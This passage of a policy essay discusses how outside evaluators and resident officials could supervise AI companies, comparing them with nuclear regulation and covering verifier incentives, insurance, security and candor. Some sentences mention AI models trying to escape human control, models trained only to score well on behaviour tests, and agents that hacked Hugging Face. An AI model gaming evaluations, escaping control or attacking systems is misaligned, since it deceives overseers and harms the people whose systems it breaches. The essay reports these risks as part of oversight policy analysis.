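LawAI objects to licensed verifiers because the company being certified would usually choose and pay them. A strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one, so competition meant to raise standards might lower them. Anthropic's criteria for its own evaluators address part of this problem because they bar evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially, but Anthropic still picks the evaluators.

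LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a company's risk loses its own money. The nuclear industry already has a similar arrangement, in which the plant owners' collective insurer receives INPO's evaluations. But an insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it would have to pay. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident does $50 billion of damage, the insurer pays for 2 percent of the harm. Insurance should therefore work better against moderate accidents than against the catastrophes that worry people most. A government could instead assign verifiers to companies and pay them from a levy on the industry. This would remove the verifiers' incentive to please the companies, but also some of the competition that attracts supporters to the idea.

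### Security and candor

Every outsider with access to a company's systems gives thieves another way in. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Attackers have already targeted METR. In March 2026 they stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

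Supervisors could do most of their work without direct access to a model's weights, as METR did at Anthropic. The best reason to give them an office at the company is that, when they had to examine a model's inner workings, they could do it on site, using the company's machines, without taking a copy of the weights.

Candor is harder to protect. Leicht predicts that if National Security Agency staff joined an AI company's chat channel, employees would stop talking freely there. Outside evaluators already know the safety teams and share their vocabulary. But Leicht also wants the evaluators to have an official's phone number and to become more adversarial once the government backs them. Employees might then be as guarded with them as with government staff, which would weaken the trust that makes the plan attractive.

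Experience at nuclear plants suggests that this would be a drawback but not a decisive one. People at Diablo Canyon never felt fully comfortable with the resident inspectors, yet the NRC learned a great deal from managers who expected worse treatment if they kept quiet. At Peach Bottom, the tip about the sleeping operators went to the regulator after the company's managers had failed to act on it. An official's presence may make some employees say less, but it will also give others someone to report problems to.

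### No agreed measure of safety

Nuclear inspectors and plant engineers could both calculate the chance that a fault would damage a reactor's core, but AI has no equivalent calculation. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for telling whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behavior, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but gives a personal view in the essay, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety when companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

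One answer is that supervision is more useful when there is no agreed measure, because a fixed rule needs a number, while an official with discretion can follow up whatever looks wrong. But without a measure, the official's decisions are harder to challenge, both for a company that feels mistreated and for a public that suspects favoritism. Even an agreed number can mislead, as it did at Davis-Besse, where the NRC's risk estimate left out corrosion of the reactor lid.

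Anthropic's threshold shows how hard it would be to write a rule today. The company had set the threshold at 2, and METR had unusually good data, but METR's estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. If a law had required Anthropic to stop work at 2, the company's lawyers could have found a respectable analysis that put the figure below 2.

As a remedy, Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their conclusions. Companies could then learn from one another's methods, scientists with no stake in faster progress could debate what the standards should be, and an evaluator who was too lenient with a company would be easier to catch. METR came closer to this in its August study of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face than it could at Anthropic, where the most useful evidence was also the most commercially sensitive.

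A public supervisor could avoid part of that conflict, because officials with a legal right to the redacted evidence could check METR's reasoning without revealing the evidence to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress do this now by subpoenaing the full report. The public would still have to trust the result without seeing all the evidence, but it would no longer have to rely on METR alone.
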